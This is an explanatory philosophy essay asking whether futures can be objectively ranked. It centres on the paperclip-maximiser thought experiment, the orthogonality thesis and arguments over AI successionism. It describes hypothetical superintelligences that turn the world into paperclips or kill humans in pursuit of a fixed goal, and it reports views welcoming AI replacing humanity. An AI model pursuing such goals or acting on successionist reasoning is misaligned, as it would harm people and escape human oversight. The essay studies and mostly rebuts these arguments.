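# Is There an Objective Measure of the Value of Futures?

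## What it means to call one future better than another

People often compare whole futures. They say that a century of peace would be better than a nuclear war, or that human extinction would be terrible even if nobody suffered in it. Some philosophers hold that one future can be better than another as a matter of fact, much as one mountain can be higher than another. Others hold that a future is better or worse only by the standards of somebody who cares how things turn out. The dispute belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what claims about good and bad mean, whether any of them are true, and what would make them true.

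Writers on the far future usually raise this dispute with the example of a machine that makes paperclips. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence, meaning a machine that far outperforms the best human brains in nearly every field, whose single, "completely arbitrary" goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom wrote that if programmers gave a machine this goal by mistake, it would start turning first the earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, had used the example on a mailing list in March 2003, some months before Bostrom's paper appeared. It is unclear who thought of it first, though the wiki of LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, credits Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* explains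 that paperclips were chosen because nobody is for or against them, as people are for curing cancer. It adds that Yudkowsky had a different accident in mind, in which the designers specify some other goal and the machine's internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to humans, but how the machine got its goal makes no difference to comparing futures.

Later writers call the machine Clippy. In Joe Carlsmith's essay *Subjectivism and moral authority*, Clippy cares only about the number of paperclips, and would still do so after learning every non-normative fact (every fact that is not about what is good or what anyone should do) and reflecting until further reflection would change nothing. This stipulation rules out the answer that Clippy cares only about paperclips because it is misinformed or has not thought enough.

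A future here means a complete course of events from now on, treated as a single thing. Three futures are enough to state most of the problem.

- **F**, the flourishing future, holds conscious beings who enjoy their lives, learn, discover things and choose freely. They need not be human. Yudkowsky, whose essay *Value is Fragile* supplies most of this description, would be content with a galaxy of strange creatures whose pleasures no human could share.
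- **P**, the paperclip future, is the one Clippy would make. It holds paperclips, no people, and perhaps no conscious beings at all.
- **E**, the empty future, holds no life and no minds, and none ever arise.

### Rankings and measures

A ranking orders futures from better to worse using the relation "at least as good as". If F is at least as good as P, but P is not at least as good as F, then F is better than P. If each is at least as good as the other, they are equally good. A ranking is transitive if, whenever F is at least as good as P and P is at least as good as E, F is also at least as good as E. It is complete if, for any two futures, at least one is at least as good as the other.

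Most people rank F highest, but Clippy ranks P highest, and people who think that value consists only in the absence of suffering hold that no future is better than E. People agree much less about how to rank P and E. In a 2013 LessWrong thread, *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, readers chose between a universe containing only a paperclip-making AI and a universe with nothing alive. One chose the AI because paperclips are a human invention and would stand as a sort of memorial. Another pointed out that such a machine has desires it can satisfy and things it can learn, which count for something on several theories of welfare. Others chose the empty universe. One thought a life obsessed with paperclips was not worth living, and several feared that the machine would stop new life from evolving. That last reason doesn't apply to E, because E is defined as staying empty.

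Someone might also decline to rank P and E. In one common use of the word, philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. (In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* this is the broader of two uses; some authors apply the word to options that can be ranked but not measured on a common scale.) If P and E were exactly equal, adding one happy afternoon to P would make it better than E, so someone who still cannot say whether the improved P is better was not treating the two as equal. Ruth Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, questions the assumption that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only possibilities, and proposes a fourth relation, parity.

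A ranking with gaps of this kind can still be consistent. For example, it can put F above both P and E without ranking P and E against each other. So a proof that no *complete* ranking of futures exists would not show that F and P cannot be ranked.

A measure gives each future a number, so that one can compare the differences between futures as well as their order. Such a measure is cardinal, while a ranking, which gives only the order, is ordinal. The table gives three made-up measures. Its last column is (F − P) ÷ (F − E), the drop from F to P as a share of the drop from F to E.

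| Measure | F | P | E | Drop from F to P, as a share of the drop from F to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| B | 10 | 9 | 0 | 10% |
| C | 10 | −2 | 0 | 120% |

Measures A and B both rank F first, P second and E last, but they differ on how much better each future is than the next. On A, replacing F with P loses nine tenths of the difference in value between a flourishing universe and an empty one, compared with one tenth on B. Suppose someone uses expected value to choose between P for certain and a gamble that brings F with some probability and E otherwise. The gamble is worth taking on A if the chance of F is above 10 per cent, and on B if it is above 90 per cent. On C, P is worse than an empty universe, so any gamble between F and E is better than P.

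The particular numbers have no meaning on their own. If we double every entry for measure A and add 30, F, P and E become 50, 32 and 30, but the share lost is still 18 ÷ 20, or 90 per cent. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit likewise changes the readings but not the ratios between temperature differences.

This matters because warnings about the far future tend to be claims about amounts of value. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that a future whose makers did not inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. Someone who accepts measure B ranks F above P but can still reject that claim. There might also be a ranking without any measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) compares "better" with "taller" and "scarier": a taller person has more height, but it is far from obvious that a scarier horror film contains more of some quantity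 called scariness. A ranking is enough for preferring F to P, but working out how much to give up for a slightly better chance of F requires something closer to a measure.

### Better for whom

"F is better than P" can mean at least three things, and arguments about paperclips often slide between them.

Calling a future F better than a future P can mean that F is better *for someone*, in the sense of welfare: that person's life goes better in F. F is better than P for the people who would live in F, if we can compare a life with never having lived.

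It can mean that F is better *relative to a valuer*, that is, by the standards of someone in particular. F is better relative to nearly every human being, and P is better relative to Clippy. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) illustrates this reading with a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. Whether the machine would accept that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, depends on what "negative utility" means. If it means fewer games won, the claim is false, and a very intelligent machine will recognize that. If it means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the machine may well recognize that the claim is true and pursue its goal anyway.

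Value relative to a valuer is different from welfare, and Fletcher, in *The Locative Analysis of Good For Formulated and Defended*, warns against confusing them. X can have reason to favour something that does not add to X's well-being. Suppose that Clippy, having used up everything else, takes its own body apart for wire. The outcome is excellent by Clippy's standards, but it is hard to see how it benefits Clippy.

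Finally, the sentence can mean that F is better *full stop*. Philosophers call this goodness simpliciter. One proposal is to understand it as goodness from "the point of view of the universe", though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is hard to explain how a universe could have a point of view. Another is to add up what is good for each individual. Some philosophers think the notion is a mistake. Philippa Foot argued that calling something simply good is shorthand for calling it good for some unmentioned person, and Richard Kraut and Christine Korsgaard each hold that nothing is good without being good for someone. Cosker-Rowland's *In defence of good simpliciter* (2015) examines the sceptics' arguments and concludes that none of them gives good reason to drop the idea. The dispute matters for comparing futures because E contains nobody for whom anything could be good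 or bad, so anyone who rejects goodness simpliciter has to explain in other terms what makes E worse than F.

### Three meanings of "objective"

The word "objective" is also ambiguous. In one sense, a claim is objective if it is *stance-independent*, meaning that it is true whatever anyone, actual or idealised, thinks, wants or feels about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond worth $1,000. The diamond is carbon whatever people think, and everybody could be wrong about that, but its worth depends on opinion because it would be worth more if we all thought it was.

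"Objective" can also mean *neutral between agents*. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts what is good for someone in particular with "objective or agent-neutral goods", which are good from everyone's point of view. The word is also used to mean *agreed on by every well-informed reasoner*. Here "well-informed" must cover only the non-normative facts, because if it also covered facts about value, the existence of such facts would trivially guarantee agreement about value.

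A ranking of futures can be objective in the senses of agreement and neutrality without being stance-independent. In a universe whose only reasoners are copies of Clippy, each copy wants as many paperclips as possible, no matter who makes them. When fully informed, they all rank P above F, and P is better from each copy's point of view, so the ranking is objective in both of those senses. But if the reasoners had instead been copies of Staply, Carlsmith's name for an AI that maximises staples, they would all have supported a different ranking. The copies of Clippy could even all be wrong, because F might be better whatever anyone thinks.

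If each copy instead cares only about paperclips it has made itself, the copies can still agree on every claim of the form "this future is better relative to copy number twelve". They can therefore agree on the facts about value, but value is no longer neutral, because no single ranking of futures is correct from everyone's point of view.

### Realism and antirealism

Moral realism, in the sense relevant to futures, is the view that there are stance-independent truths about what is good, bad, right or wrong. Moral antirealism is the denial of that view, and it covers three positions that explain "F is better than P" differently. A noncognitivist thinks that someone who says this is expressing an attitude, such as approval of F, rather than trying to state a truth. An error theorist thinks the speaker is trying to state a truth but fails, because the world contains nothing of the kind that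 would make the sentence true. A non-objectivist thinks the sentence can be true because of something about those who do the valuing, as with the price of the diamond.

Not all philosophers define realism this way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), a realist need only think that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. By that definition, a subjectivist who holds that "F is better than P" is true because of what human beings value is a weak sort of realist. The entry on anti-realism calls the weaker view "minimal" realism and the stronger one "robust" realism. Carlsmith, by contrast, classifies some self-described realists as subjectivists because their theories contain nothing, outside both the human and Clippy, that favours either. Two people can thus agree about every detail of the paperclip case and disagree about whether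 they are realists. The stronger definition is the useful one here, because the reply that preferring F is arbitrary challenges stance-independence.

Realism in this strong sense does not by itself put F above P, since everyone can be wrong about a stance-independent fact. Nor does it entail that the same values apply to everyone. The entry on anti-realism describes a hypothetical person who believes that different castes have different duties and that this is simply how the universe is, which makes that person both a relativist and a realist.

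### The orthogonality thesis

According to the orthogonality thesis, a mind like Clippy, both brilliant and devoted to paperclips, is possible. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes intelligence and final goals as independent axes, so that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and "intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The "almost" allows for exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold complicated goals, or an intelligent mind that strongly wants to be stupid and so would not stay intelligent for long.

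Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not what is good. He illustrates this with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains unless they will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this indifference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could be irrational in Parfit's sense and still plan superbly. Similarly, even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasped them would necessarily act on them, the thesis could still be true, as long as a mind could excel at planning but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp those facts.

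Yudkowsky's wording commits him to more than the possibility of Clippy. In a list of claims that the economist Bryan Caplan answered, Yudkowsky grouped "AIs are not automatically nice" with "moral internalism is false". Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely accepts a moral claim is at least somewhat motivated by it. Caplan (2016) agreed about niceness and mistakenly assumed that the other phrases meant roughly the same thing. Internalism is a thesis about moral judgement. Someone can accept it and still grant that Clippy is possible, for instance by supposing that Clippy never makes a sincere moral judgement.

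A realist who thinks P is in fact a catastrophe and an antirealist who thinks nothing is bad in itself can therefore both accept orthogonality. Both can also dispute whether capable minds would tend to rank futures the same way, since minds that rank them differently could be possible but rare. The argument that preferring one future to another is arbitrary uses orthogonality only to establish that an opponent could reason as well as anyone and still prefer P.

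## The argument that preferring one future to another is arbitrary

Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* is the best-known statement of what would be lost in a paperclip future. It contains both predictions about what minds without human values would do and judgements about what the results would be worth. The objection that such views are arbitrary can be raised only against the judgements.

One of the predictions concerns boredom. People tend to expect any intelligent mind to tire of repetition. Yudkowsky argues that most minds built to maximise something would explore only while exploring was useful, and would then keep repeating the best option they had found. He regards the human desire for novelty for its own sake as just one mechanism that evolution happened to produce. He also argues that such minds would not make things we value by accident, because valuable things appear only when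 something that values them works to create them.

Yudkowsky imagines three minds, each with all but one part of human value. A mind without boredom replays a single excellent experience forever. A mind that wants the feelings people enjoy, but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A mind that places no value on experience makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky is unsure whether this case is possible. He judges that each of these futures would be worth almost nothing. Value is "fragile" because omitting a single part can destroy nearly all of it, though not every omission would.

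In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith looks for a general argument behind these examples. The closest candidate is "extremal Goodhart". Suppose that two ways of scoring futures, the true one and a slightly wrong one, agree fairly well on familiar cases. A powerful optimiser searches far beyond them for whatever scores highest on the slightly wrong one. If the two scores stop agreeing there, the top score is no evidence about true value, and we should expect the winning future to be worth about as much as a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith notes that this is not a proof, since someone would still have to show when and why the scores stop agreeing.

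Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the case more cautiously in *Losing the Future*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They guess that a superintelligence is significantly less than 50 per cent likely to care about consciousness, and less likely still to care about happy consciousness, but neither outcome would shock them.

Yudkowsky expects someone to object that all this is "provincial", and that we should let the future go its own way. He replies in *Value is Fragile* that wanting a strange and wonderful future is itself a value that some humans have. Changing human morals for the better requires a criterion of what counts as better, which exists in "our brains alone". This is a good answer to someone who hopes that a future without human influence will turn out wonderful anyway. But it invites a more radical objection. If the criterion exists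 only in human brains, and Clippy has a different one, why call a universe of paperclips a loss, rather than a loss by our criterion?

### The premises and the conclusion

The radical objection has three premises.

- **P1.** No stance-independent measure ranks futures.
- **P2.** Without such a measure, preferring one future to another is arbitrary.
- **P3.** An arbitrary preference gives no reason to act.
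- **Conclusion.** The value of the future gives no reason to prevent a paperclip future.

P1 and P2 entail that preferring F, the flourishing future, to the paperclip future is arbitrary. P3 then entails that this preference gives no reason to act. Reaching the conclusion also requires assuming that the value of a future can give someone a reason only through a stance-independent ranking or through somebody's preference. With that assumption, the argument is valid: if the premises are true, the conclusion must be too. Someone could reject the assumption if they believed in a stance-independent duty to keep conscious life going that didn't depend on any ranking of outcomes. But that person is already a moral realist and is unlikely to find the rest of the argument tempting.

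"Measure" in P1 has to include rankings that don't assign amounts of value, even those that leave some pairs of futures unranked. If it were a stance-independent fact that F is better than the paperclip future, that fact alone would give full objective support to preferring F.

The conclusion covers only the value of the future, and leaves alone any reason that comes from harm to people now alive.

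### Who argues this way, and how far they go

*The AGI Optimist's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, gives the argument in nearly pure form. It argues that if human existence and welfare have no objective moral worth, it is "ultimately deeply unimportant" whether the universe consists of flourishing humans, suffering chickens or paperclips, and nobody should worry much about AI destroying the world. If they do have objective worth, the post argues, a superintelligence would discover this and would not make worthless paperclips. The author believes that the fate of humanity matters, but argues that people who worry about AI cannot consistently believe the same. One commenter replied that our survival "need not be 'objectively' important to be important to us", which accepts P1 but rejects the conclusion the author drew from it.

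Matthew Barnett, who writes about the ethics and economics of AI, has defended a related view at much greater length. He thinks that favouring human values over those of AIs is largely arbitrary from an impartial moral perspective. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he compares a person's desire for a luxury wristwatch with an AI's desire to make a paperclip. Taken alone, the person's desire doesn't seem to him significantly more worthy than the AI's. Either desire might belong to a conscious being who gets satisfaction from fulfilling it, so a civilisation of conscious paperclip makers could contain a great deal of value. Barnett concludes that getting AIs to share human preferences may be roughly neutral under total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest sum of wellbeing or satisfied preferences.

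This differs considerably from the argument in P1 to P3, because Barnett compares futures by a measure. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he calls the distinctions between silicon and carbon, or between deep learning and natural selection, arbitrary given that what counts is having experiences or preferences. A paperclip future with no conscious beings would have no positive value on the version of his measure that counts only experience. He also doubts that real AIs would resemble Clippy, since they learn largely from human data and would probably pick up human concepts of what is valuable.

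A commenter on the *Reflection* complained that Barnett seemed to move between three claims: that human extinction might be fine if it led to higher utility, that harm to humanlike AIs matters as much as harm to humans, and that the benefits of AI to people now alive outweigh the risks. The commenter found only the first abhorrent. Barnett replied that the death of every human would be "a devastating tragedy". But he denies that it would destroy nearly all the value the future could hold, since a civilisation of AIs could go on without us.

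Barnett is not a moral realist, and he grants that utilitarianism is itself arbitrary from a sufficiently neutral point of view. He is still a utilitarian, though he also has a special concern for his family, his friends and other living people. Barnett, the writer best known for calling the preference for human values arbitrary, therefore accepts P1 and something like P2. He evidently rejects P3, since he continues to act on values he regards as arbitrary.

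Some other people would welcome AI successors because they think the successors would have more pleasure or more intelligence, according to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), and they rely on a measure they take to be neutral. The "hypercosmopolitans" in *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* come closer to the argument's conclusion, since they hold that it does not matter how alien future minds are, or whether those minds experience joy, love or anything else.

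### The empty planet

Carlsmith's *Subjectivism and moral authority* uses a case to show what it would be like for P1 to be true. You and Clippy come across an empty planet. You want to make it a utopia, and Clippy wants to turn it into paperclips. Neither of you is willing to divide it, trade or coexist, so you fight. If there are no facts about value independent of you both, this fight is no different, from an impartial perspective, from one between Clippy and Staply, the staple maximiser. You and Clippy are each trying to impose your will on the other, and "the universe isn't 'rooting' for either of you".

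The details of the case exclude other moral considerations. The planet has no inhabitants who could have a prior claim to it or suffer. You are as unwilling to compromise as Clippy is, which Carlsmith marks as important, so you can't complain that Clippy broke a norm of cooperation that you kept. Your only remaining argument is that what you would build is better.

An observer with no values could still see how your fight with Clippy differs from a fight between Clippy and Staply. If you beat Clippy, there will be creatures on the planet who enjoy their lives, whereas a fight between Clippy and Staply will end with office supplies whoever wins. The observer doesn't care about this difference, but only because it doesn't care about anything. Since you do care, it's hard to see why you should take the observer's indifference as a guide. Getting from the empty planet to P2 would require the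 further premise that a preference is arbitrary unless an observer with no values would share it, which would make every preference arbitrary.

Carlsmith uses the case to ask whether a view on which value depends on the valuer can explain the authority that morality seems to have over people who don't care about it, not to argue for indifference. He suspects that objective values would not be enough to explain it either. If the sum of pleasure were the one true standard of value, you could tell Clippy that it was failing to maximise the thing to be maximised, but it would not follow that you had the standing to demand that it stop.

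### Three senses of "arbitrary"

A preference may be arbitrary in the sense of being *unreasoned*, *contingent* or *partial*. It is unreasoned if someone has it for no reason, like a shopper who takes one of two identical tins of soup and would have been just as happy with the other. It is contingent if it depends on a history that could have gone differently. It is partial if it favours one side. A preference can be arbitrary in some of these senses but not others. A father's love for his daughter is partial, and it is contingent because he might have had a different child, but it is not unreasoned, since he would not be just as happy with a replacement.

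**Unreasoned.** P3 is most plausible when "arbitrary" means unreasoned. If nothing about F counts in its favour, an inclination towards it seems a poor reason to give anything up. But people who prefer F can point out that it contains beings who enjoy their lives, learn and choose freely. An opponent can ask why enjoyment counts, and then question each answer until there are no more. The moral realist runs out of answers too, and eventually says that enjoyment just is good. The shopper is in a different position, having no answer to begin with. The opponent might insist that only a stance-independent fact can properly end the questioning. That assumes every reason has to be stance-independent, which antirealists who believe in reasons deny. So on this reading P2 assumes most of what the argument is meant to prove.

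The preference for F is certainly **contingent** in part. Yudkowsky says this about boredom, and in a passage Carlsmith quotes, he says the choice of what to value has "unbounded degrees of freedom", whereas reality corrects false beliefs. But a stance-independent measure would not remove the contingency. Carlsmith remarks that if pleasure were objectively the only good and you happened to care about pleasure, "you just got lucky", since Clippy couldn't help the goal its makers gave it. According to P2, the contingency is due to the lack of a measure, but it might exist with or without one.

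P3 is also much harder to believe on this reading. Two people may be friends only because a teacher once sat them at the same desk. When one of them falls ill, the other has a reason to visit, and remembering how they met does not weaken that reason. A more serious worry about contingent origins is that a process unaffected by the truth is unlikely to have led us to it. But that worry presupposes a truth about which future is better, and according to P1 there is none.

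The argument from contingency also applies to differences among humans, which people who use it against human values usually don't intend. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with pleasant illusions, which Yudkowsky thinks would destroy almost all value. If they still held those views after reflection, they would in effect be paperclippers relative to Yudkowsky. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, have similar brains and habits of thought, but if each group could remake the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss and negative utilitarians would leave it empty. Even one person's values may shift after reading a book. If contingency left us no reason to prefer our own values, no human group would have a reason to prefer its values to another group's, and perhaps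 I would have no reason to prefer my values today to the ones I hold next year.

People who object to putting humans first often mean that the preference is arbitrary in the sense of being **partial**. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who finds it "kind of arrogant" to think that our form should last for ever. They also cite a report that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans against digital life. Barnett makes the same charge against what he calls human species preservationism. He says that view would make it acceptable to delay a cure for ageing by a hundred years, with the loss of billions of lives, to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

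Whether the charge applies to a preference for F depends on what "favouring a side" means. Every preference is partial in the thin sense that it belongs to someone, but its content can be impartial. The beings in F need not be human, and someone can want F without expecting to gain from it. Yudkowsky and Soares use "valuable" in a broad, cosmopolitan sense that includes alien civilisations. They add that most possible minds are not cosmopolitan, so a person who wants many kinds of mind to flourish has reason not to hand the universe to one that would crowd out the rest. Clippy would not accept this standard, but the standard does not favour humans as such.

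Some people do favour humans as such. In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. She opposes replacing humanity with AIs because she prefers her own kind, a preference she describes as hardwired. She would not have her relatives killed or sterilised to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. If P3 means that partial preferences give no reasons, then she has no reason of her own to favour her family, which few people will accept. A commenter replied that he has a hardwired preference for hurting those who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. His example seems to show that being hardwired isn't enough to justify a preference, but it doesn't show that partiality itself is wrong. We object to partiality in a judge because a judge ought to be impartial, and someone who says that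 all of us ought to be impartial between possible futures is making a moral claim. If P1 is true, that claim has no more stance-independent support than Panickssery's preference.

The argument is persuasive largely because it switches between these senses. The usual evidence that our preferences are arbitrary is that evolution produced them or that they favour carbon over silicon, which bears on whether they are contingent or partial. But the claim that nobody should act on an arbitrary preference appeals to us because we think of the shopper and the tins, where the preference is unreasoned. Anyone who uses one sense throughout has to defend either a version of P2 that antirealists have no reason to accept or a version of P3 that would rule out most people's reasons for looking after their friends and children.

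### Why the argument does not favour paperclips or indifference

If the premises are true after all, they also apply to Clippy. No stance-independent measure ranks the paperclip future above F, so by P2 Clippy's preference is arbitrary, and by P3 it gives Clippy no reason to make paperclips.

The argument does not support indifference either. Being indifferent between F and the paperclip future means treating them as equally good, which is itself a way of ranking them. If no stance-independent measure ranks the two futures, none ranks them as equal. P2 therefore applies as much to someone who would let a coin decide between them as to someone who would fight for F.

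A defender might say that with no reason on either side, it is sensible to do nothing and save the effort. But the wish to save effort is also a preference, and no stance-independent measure ranks a future in which I am tired below one in which I am rested, unless my comfort has an objective standing that the happiness of everyone in F lacks. The same objection applies to the advice in *The AGI Optimist's Dilemma* that, if there are no moral facts, "you shouldn't worry much". If every preference is arbitrary and arbitrary preferences give no reasons, there is no reason to stop worrying either. Someone can consistently accept all of this and believe that nobody has a reason to do anything, but that belief doesn't support any advice.

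The argument does not support people who think that an AI takeover would be a good thing. The *Taxonomy* mentions a 2023 survey in which 10 per cent of respondents said that the universe would be better without humans. They may have reasons for ranking that future higher, but they cannot defend the ranking by denying that any future is better than another. Likewise, if P1 is true, Yudkowsky can say that a paperclip future is nearly worthless by a standard that he and most other people share, and can act on that standard, but he cannot claim that it is objective.

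### Which premise each reply denies

Moral realists deny P1, as do those who propose intelligence or pleasure as a measure that is neutral between valuers. A realist still has to explain how we could know the objective ranking, because otherwise our preference for F might match it only by luck.

Idealising subjectivists, who ground value in what a person would want after fuller information and reflection, can accept P1 and deny P2. They think a preference can be mistaken or well supported by the person's own standard, so it need not be unreasoned. Constructivists also deny P2, because they think that truths about value follow from the standpoint of an agent who already values something. Yudkowsky's story of the Pebblesorters is about imaginary aliens who care only about heaping pebbles in correct numbers. It supports another reason to deny P2, which is that our word "good" already names a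 definite standard, and F meets it whatever the aliens care about. If capable minds with different starting points would all come to prefer F, P1 could still be true, but the preference would be far less contingent than P2 suggests.

Those who think there can be reasons without an objective ranking dispute P3. They can grant that the preference for F is contingent, and even partial, and still hold that it gives the people who have it a reason to act.

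## Measures proposed as neutral between all valuers

P1, the premise that no stance-independent measure ranks futures, has to mean that no such measure ranks them from worse to better. Otherwise it would be false, because the mass of hydrogen in a future and the number of stars don't depend on what anyone thinks, and either would put futures in order. So would the number of paperclips, which Clippy might propose and which doesn't depend on Clippy's opinion. Anyone who hopes to refute P1 by producing a measure therefore needs a reason to think that futures with higher scores are better. It isn't enough that they like what the measure counts, because Clippy could give the same reason for counting paperclips.

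### Entropy, complexity and intelligence

Journalists and critics call people who welcome AI as humanity's successor "successionists". Some successionists appeal to a physical or functional quantity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) says they see AI as "our rightful heir" and think it wrong to hold the machines back, or even to align them with human values. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes this definition and complains that the label covers too few people. Torres argues that many in Silicon Valley also want digital beings to take over from the human species, but want those beings to be transformed humans, not machines built from scratch. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that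 starts a computer's main software, and Musk seems to have meant humanity. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the post as a sign that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines.

"Success" implies a goal. Accelerationists, technologists who want AI to develop as fast as possible, are more explicit about theirs. According to AI Frontiers, they seek to maximise intelligence, complexity and energy use. Guillaume Verdon, their best-known writer, argues that anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe should not stay attached to the human form, and has urged people to follow the "will of the universe".

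Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements of matter would look the same from outside, and it rises whenever energy spreads out. Clippy's factories would use energy at least as readily as the inhabitants of F, so we have no reason to expect F to score higher than P. Entropy rises even in E, as the stars burn out. Squeezing matter into a black hole raises its entropy enormously, so someone who ranked futures by total entropy should want the largest possible black holes.

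The standard mathematical measure of an object's complexity, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of the object. P scores low, since a short program can print "paperclip" many times. But the highest score goes to random noise, which no program can compress, so a cloud of gas would score higher than F. *Alignment and Succession*, a LessWrong post about successionism, rejects entropy, its opposite, and Kolmogorov complexity as definitions of value. Under other definitions of complexity, noise and endless repetition both score low, and these definitions come closer to what people admire in a rainforest or a city. But people choose among them by checking which ones score rainforests and cities highly, so they must already have some idea of what is worth having.

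Intelligence also fails to distinguish F from P, because Clippy is extremely intelligent in Bostrom's sense of the word.

Dan Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, has a subtler proposal. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* describes his hope for a "worthy successor" to humanity. David Shapiro's *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) connects this with what Faggella calls "potentia", which Shapiro tentatively glosses as the spark of life. If potentia is power, as the Latin suggests, Clippy has plenty of it. If instead a successor is worthy only when its existence would be good, then P, which contains only paperclips, can fail the test. But worthiness in this second sense is not a physical measure of value, because anyone using it still needs to know what makes one successor worthier than another.

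The philosopher G. E. Moore gave a general form of this difficulty in 1903. If "better" simply meant "containing more entropy", anyone who understood the words would know the answer to "this future contains more entropy, but is it better?", just as they know that a bachelor is unmarried. But people can understand the question and still disagree about the answer. Moore concluded that no natural property is what "good" means. The question also stays open if we replace entropy with complexity, intelligence or the number of paperclips.

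The usual objection to Moore's open question argument is that two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. For centuries people could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it was. Perhaps goodness is entropy in the same way. The objection is fair, so the open question can't rule out that some physical quantity is goodness. But it does show that an accelerationist needs evidence for this and can't establish it by definition. Chemists had samples of water, and its composition explained how the samples behaved. The nearest thing to a sample of goodness is a case where nearly everyone agrees which of two outcomes is better, and entropy fits those cases badly. For example, a burning library produces entropy much faster than an intact one, but nearly everyone agrees that the fire is the worse outcome.

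Accelerationists sometimes appeal instead to the direction of history, arguing that life has grown more intelligent over time, so a future with still more intelligence is the natural next step. But the fact that a process tends towards a result does not show that the result is good, and on the longest timescale the universe tends towards a cold state in which nothing happens. Shapiro, who once found the successionist view convincing, still accepts that machines will surpass people at almost everything that matters, but rejects the step from "superior" to "must take over the cosmos". Shapiro asks those who call humanity inferior "by what standard" they judge it. Shapiro's other arguments, such as that nobody would invest in a replacement for humanity, address whether humanity will be replaced, not whether that would be good.

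*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation of why such views spread. People who help build AI despite believing it is dangerous feel a tension, which they can relieve by deciding that it would be good for AI to replace us. Even if this explanation is right, the views could still be true. Some people who can imagine a good successor would judge it by what it kept of humanity rather than by a neutral measure. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that human beings have absolute intrinsic value and that we should try to prevent our extinction. If we went extinct anyway, they would want a successor that could preserve humanity's value and pass it on.

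The computer scientist Richard Sutton has said that human extinction would be acceptable if we were really holding the universe back from being "the best universe that it could". Almost any moral realist could agree with this, because the statement doesn't specify what makes a universe the best.

### The sum of pleasure and suffering

Total wellbeing is a more promising measure, because it counts something that matters to the beings who have it. In its simplest version, hedonistic total utilitarianism, a future's score is all the pleasure in it minus all the suffering. This looks neutral, since a unit of pleasure counts equally in a human, a shrimp or a machine.

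By this measure, the score of P depends on whether Clippy's machinery is conscious. If it is not, P contains no pleasure or suffering, so it scores zero and ties with E. If it is, P could score almost anything. Suppose that F holds a trillion beings with 10 units of net pleasure each, so it scores 10 trillion. If Clippy runs its factories with a hundred trillion simple minds, and each gets 0.2 units of pleasure from bending wire well, P scores 20 trillion and beats F. If the same minds work better when driven by a faint unease, worth minus 0.2 units each, P scores minus 20 trillion and is far worse than an empty universe. Someone who ranks futures this way can't say whether a paperclip future is a catastrophe without knowing whether the factories contain minds and what those minds feel.

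Other theories of welfare give different answers. Carl Shulman, who writes about the ethics of digital minds, raised them in *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*. The table shows what each would count.

| Theory of welfare | What it could count in P | What could lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism: pleasure is good and suffering bad | Pleasure, if the machinery is conscious and pleasure helps to make paperclips | Suffering, if that works better; nothing counts if the machinery is not conscious |
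| Desire theories: it is good for someone to get what they want | A very strong desire for paperclips, satisfied on a cosmic scale | Desires that Clippy cannot satisfy |
| Objective lists: certain things are good for anyone who has them | Knowledge, learning, growth | No friendship, love or play |
| Perfectionism: it is good to excel at what minds can do | Great feats of science and engineering | Nearly all of them serve one purpose |

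Shulman thought the existence of Clippy, the paperclip maximiser, was better than nothing, leaving aside its effects on others, but far worse than the best use of the same resources. Another participant asked why only the hedonistic score could be either positive or negative. Clippy may want paperclips in parts of the universe it can never reach, and if frustrated desires count against a future, the score could be negative on desire theories too. Someone else doubted that what we know about satisfaction and growth in human lives applies to such a machine. Another concern was that Clippy might run detailed simulations of its ancestors, so that a future apparently without people would contain a great many of them, possibly suffering.

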